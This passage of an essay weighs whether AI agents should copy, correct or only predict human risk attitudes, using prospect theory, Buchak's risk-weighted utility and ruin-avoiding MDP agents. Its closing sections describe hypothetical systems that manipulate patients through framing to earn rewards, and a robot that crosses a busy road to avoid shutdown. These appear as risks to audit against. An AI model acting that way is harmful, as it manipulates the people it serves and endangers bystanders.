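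A corrected robot, with undistorted probabilities and $\lambda=1$ but the same exponent of 0.88, would carry out the procedure, which it would value at +4.7. It would go ahead even if the complication added 1,850 days, although the procedure adds more time than it saves on average once the complication adds more than 990. The correction removes the patient's reasons for caution but keeps the curve that makes each further day of a long illness count for less. If that curve only reflects how people react to large numbers, and not how bad the days would be, it needs correcting too. Expected utility theory can't settle which it reflects, because the theory allows utility curves of any shape.

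Infante and colleagues object to the whole approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, with consistent preferences that errors hide. To test this model, they imagine a customer named Joe, who is more likely to choose a cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has unlimited information and extraordinary intelligence, memory and self-control. None of these abilities implies that the cake's position would stop affecting him. Removing every error of reasoning may therefore leave preferences that still depend on the display, with no consistent preference underneath to recover.

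In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. He bases it on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well the person reasons. This may explain why a decision made for someone should be consistent. But if two of the patient's answers conflict, the robot still needs a reason to follow one and discard the other.

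The claim that probability weighting is an error seems strongest when the patient has a false belief. A patient who thinks that 4 in 100 people suffer the complication is mistaken, and the robot should use the correct figure. As with the delivery robot's user, choices alone can't separate such a belief from a distorted weight, but an interviewer could ask the patient how many people in 100 suffer the complication, and only a wrong answer would show an error about chances.

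### Keeping some parts and dropping others

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a person who knows the odds and still cares more about the worst case can be perfectly rational. In expected utility theory, preferences depend on how much a person values each outcome and how likely they think it is. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds a third attitude, which determines how much worse outcomes count compared with better ones. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best as $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $p_i$ as their probabilities, risk-weighted expected utility is

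$$\mathrm{REU}=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i+\dots+p_n)\,\bigl[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\bigr].$$

The sum starts from the worst outcome, because the person gets at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the chance of getting it. If $r(p)=p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda, Buchak's example of a cautious person, has $r(p)=p^2$.

Rhoda makes the common pair of choices in the Allais problem. She first chooses between 500,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 2,500,000, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose the larger prize has twice the utility of the smaller, and she weights each gain in utility by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The sure amount then has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.990, so she takes the sure amount. When she chooses between an 11% chance of 500,000 and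 a 10% chance of 2,500,000, the values are 0.012 and 0.020, so she takes the chance at the larger prize.

If Rhoda values all days equally, she would refuse the medical procedure. Her $r$ gives the 1% complication a weight of $1-0.99^2=0.0199$, about twice its probability, so the procedure is worth −2.1 days to her.

Buchak's theory resembles CPT in that an outcome's weight depends on its rank, but it treats gains and losses alike. Someone who wants to respect only part of a person's CPT attitudes might choose the opposite part. Losing what one has can be painful, so the robot should perhaps respect loss aversion and drop probability weighting as a mistake about chances. With $\lambda=2.25$, the exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the procedure is worth +1.2 and the robot goes ahead. These are the decisions of five possible robots (their values are in different units, so only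 the signs are comparable):

| Robot | Value of the procedure | Decision | Longest complication it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all the 1992 parameters | −17.9 | Does nothing | 140 days |
| Uses Rhoda's $r(p)=p^2$ | −2.1 | Does nothing | 490 days |
| Keeps loss aversion, drops probability weighting | +1.2 | Operates | 740 days |
| Minimises expected days of illness | +3.9 | Operates | 990 days |
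| Drops both, keeps the utility curve | +4.7 | Operates | 1,850 days |

If the complication lasts 600 days, probability weighting determines whether the robot acts. With the 1992 weights and $\lambda$ set to 1, which removes loss aversion, the value is −4.1 and the robot still does nothing. The designer's view of loss aversion would matter more if the complication lasted 800 days, because loss aversion would then stop a robot with undistorted probabilities from acting, which it doesn't do at 600 days.

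An agent can respect loss aversion and still maximize expected utility, as long as the reference point is fixed. A patient may give more weight to losing a day of health than to gaining one, and a utility function with a kink at their present state of health expresses this. Neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory allows the kink to move when someone describes the same outcomes differently. A designer could therefore respect the patient's aversion to losing health without letting the wording of a consent form determine what counts as a loss. This still assumes that the loss would be as bad to live through as the patient expects, which can't be inferred from choices alone.

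Buchak's defence of risk-weighting has met several objections. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility can accommodate the same preferences if the description of an outcome includes the gamble that produced it. Ten days saved by a risky procedure can then have a different utility from ten days saved by a safe one. Buchak replies that the resulting utilities mean little by themselves. In one of her examples, the best outcome of a gamble gets a utility of 2.4 and the worst gets 5.1, although the person would prefer the best if offered either for certain. Adding a constant to all the original utilities can even change how the new utilities rank the outcomes.

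The dispute doesn't change what a robot does, because both descriptions imply the same choices. But if Pettigrew is right, the case for correcting human risk attitudes is weaker, since a designer can no longer reject a cautious preference just because a simple expected-utility model can't represent it.

Pettigrew also objects that Rhoda's values make poor estimates. Suppose a bet on a fair coin toss pays 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. An expected-utility agent values a bet on heads and a bet on tails at 50 each, and Rhoda values them at 25 each. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility agent and 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak answers that the value of an option is for choosing between options and need not be an accurate forecast. This suggests that a robot should keep its forecasts separate from the values it uses to choose. If a hospital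 uses the robot's output to plan its beds, it needs the expected number of days, not the risk-weighted number.

Another critic, Rachael Briggs, points out that Rhoda may turn down free information, even with a small reward attached, because she knows it would lead her to make a choice she now disapproves of. Buchak answers that Rhoda can either treat her later choices as if they were someone else's or make a plan and stick to it. People find it hard to stick to plans, but a designer can fix an agent's policy in advance. Briggs also objects that, under Buchak's theory, part of a plan has no stable value of its own, which makes decisions harder to simplify. Buchak counts this as a disadvantage of her theory, and whole-return CPT agents have a similar problem because the Bellman equation no longer holds for them.

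Even if these replies succeed, they don't oblige a robot to be cautious. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as rational and denies only that rationality requires it. If both attitudes are permissible, the reason to use Rhoda's $r$ for her treatment must be that it is hers. Bottomley and Williamson (2023) think in *Rational risk‐aversion* that no existing theory of rational choice handles risk adequately. They consider expected utility too restrictive but also reject Buchak's alternative.

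None of this supports copying the full risk attitude in the 1992 theory. Rhoda gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of 0.0001, whereas the 1992 weighting curve gives it 0.055. She is cautious because she is concerned about the worst case, and that concern doesn't justify overpaying for a lottery ticket.

### Caution and desperation without CPT

Some of the attitudes that CPT describes may be sensible responses to the risk of ruin. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* studies an agent whose position is a number, such as its savings. If the number falls to zero, the agent can never recover. Its reward at each step is the change in its position, and it maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

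In the paper's main example of a growing environment, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average of +5.1. The best policy still takes the safe action in the 30 positions closest to zero, where a single loss would end the run.

The difference comes from the continuation value, which is the discounted value of everything that can still happen after the present step. For simplicity, suppose it is 76 wherever the agent survives and −95 in the catastrophe. Far from zero, the risky action is worth $0.65\times(24+76)+0.35\times(-30+76)=81$ and the safe action $1+76=77$, so the agent gambles. Near zero, the bad result has a continuation value of −95 instead of 76, so the risky action is worth only 21. The agent values the loss of 30 as before, but the loss would now also cause the catastrophe.

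In a declining environment, the same reasoning leads the agent to take risks. In the paper's example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 40% and otherwise subtracts 50, an average of −18. The catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000. From position 10, the safe action leads straight to catastrophe and is worth about −95,000. The gamble is worth about −87,000 because it has a 40% chance of moving the agent to position 40, where it can last a few more steps. Catastrophe is eventually certain, but discounting makes it less bad the later it comes. In all 69 declining set-ups tested in the paper, the agent gambled in the positions closest to zero.

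The paper also measures loss sensitivity by dividing the fall in value after a bad result by the rise after a good one. In the growing example, this ratio levels off at about 2.23 far from zero, close to the human median of 2.25, but the match depends on the chosen numbers. When wins and losses are equally large, the ratio is 1.55 if the agent wins 55% of the time and 4.34 if it wins 80% of the time.

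It is also a ratio of future values and doesn't imply that the agent avoids losses. At position 300 in the growing example, the future value changes by less than 1 after either result, while the immediate reward is +24 or −30, so the agent takes the risky action there despite a ratio of 2.23. Its behaviour resembles human caution only near the catastrophe.

The cautious and desperate zones also persist under noise. The paper's Q-learning agent learned them while taking half its training actions at random. Random disturbances of up to half the size of the loss changed the long-run ratio by less than 10%.

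The paper doesn't claim that this mechanism explains human behaviour, and its agent has nothing like probability weighting or sensitivity to wording. Still, people have always had to avoid ruin, and some of their risk attitudes may be adaptations to that need. If so, an agent that faces the same ruin would not need a CPT objective. It would be cautious for the same reason people are, provided its reward accurately reflects the harm of ruin and it plans far enough ahead.

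Adding loss aversion to such an agent could count the same harm twice. In the medical example, suppose a designer got 600 days by adding an allowance for the job the patient would lose to a complication of 200 days. If the patient's $\lambda$ of 2.25 comes partly from the fear of losing a job, multiplying the 600 days by $\lambda$ counts the job loss again.

Copying an adaptation can also lead to bad choices where there is no ruin to avoid. Suppose a delivery robot can either arrive 10 minutes late for certain or try a shortcut with the same average delay, which makes it punctual or 20 minutes late with equal probability. If arriving on time is the reference point, a robot with the 1992 parameters takes the shortcut, because the shape of the value curve for losses makes it risk-seeking. A person close to bankruptcy may have good reason to gamble like this, but a late parcel is not a catastrophe,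 and the shortcut could add risks for pedestrians that the robot's objective ignores.

An agent that doesn't use CPT can still act desperately. If every cautious route ends in a shutdown, a robot with a failing battery may cross a busy road to reach a charger. Designers can address this by penalising harm to others in the reward and giving the robot an acceptable way to fail, such as stopping and calling for help.

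To find out which human attitudes are adaptations, researchers could offer people the same gambles in tasks that tend to improve or worsen, with and without a state that ends the game. If people's caution changed across tasks in the same way as the optimal policy, a designer should model the danger instead of copying the caution. If people stayed cautious even when nothing could end the game, they might be applying a habit from elsewhere, or they might dislike losses. Of these, only the dislike of losses is clearly something an agent should respect.

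### Wrong models and their misuse

Lepel and Barakat warn of three risks in deploying CPT agents. The utility or weighting functions may be wrong, an agent that learns these functions from data may strengthen undesirable biases, and someone may use behavioural models to manipulate people.

Small errors in the functions can have large effects. In the medical example, lowering the weight of a 1% chance of loss from 0.040 to 0.020 raises the longest complication the copying robot would risk from 140 days to just over 300. The 1992 data are sparsest at such low probabilities.

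An agent that copies people's risk attitudes can prolong the circumstances that produced them. People with few savings often have good reason to be cautious, because a loss could ruin them. An investment agent that copied their caution would turn down gambles that are favourable on average, so they would remain close to ruin and continue to look cautious in the agent's data. Insurance against the ruinous loss might serve them better, but an agent that treats their caution as a fixed preference has no reason to suggest it.

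An agent that only predicts human risk attitudes poses as much danger of manipulation as one that copies them, because manipulation requires only an accurate prediction and some control over how people see their options. When the complication lasts 300 days, a clinic that earns money from the procedure could talk about the 10 days that the patient is about to lose. The same CPT model predicts that the patient will accept after this description and refuse if the clinic speaks of 10 days to be gained, although both descriptions are true. As in Chicken, a system that earns reward for each acceptance could find the profitable wording by trial and error.

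Lepel and Barakat call for careful calibration and validation, openness about the model's assumptions, and suitable safeguards, which they don't specify. One option is to compute each important decision under several plausible reference points and weighting functions. If the answer changes, as it does for the 300-day complication, the robot should refer the decision to the patient or a doctor. The patient should hear the odds as counts, such as 1 person in 100, and see the choice described both as a gain and as a loss.

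The agent that predicts a person's choice should also receive no reward for changing that choice, and it should not control the reference point. An auditor could check this with simulated patients who differ only in loss aversion. If the agent describes the same procedure to them in different words, it is probably using their risk attitudes to steer them. The test would miss a slanted description given to every patient, so the auditor would also have to compare acceptance rates with those under a neutral description.
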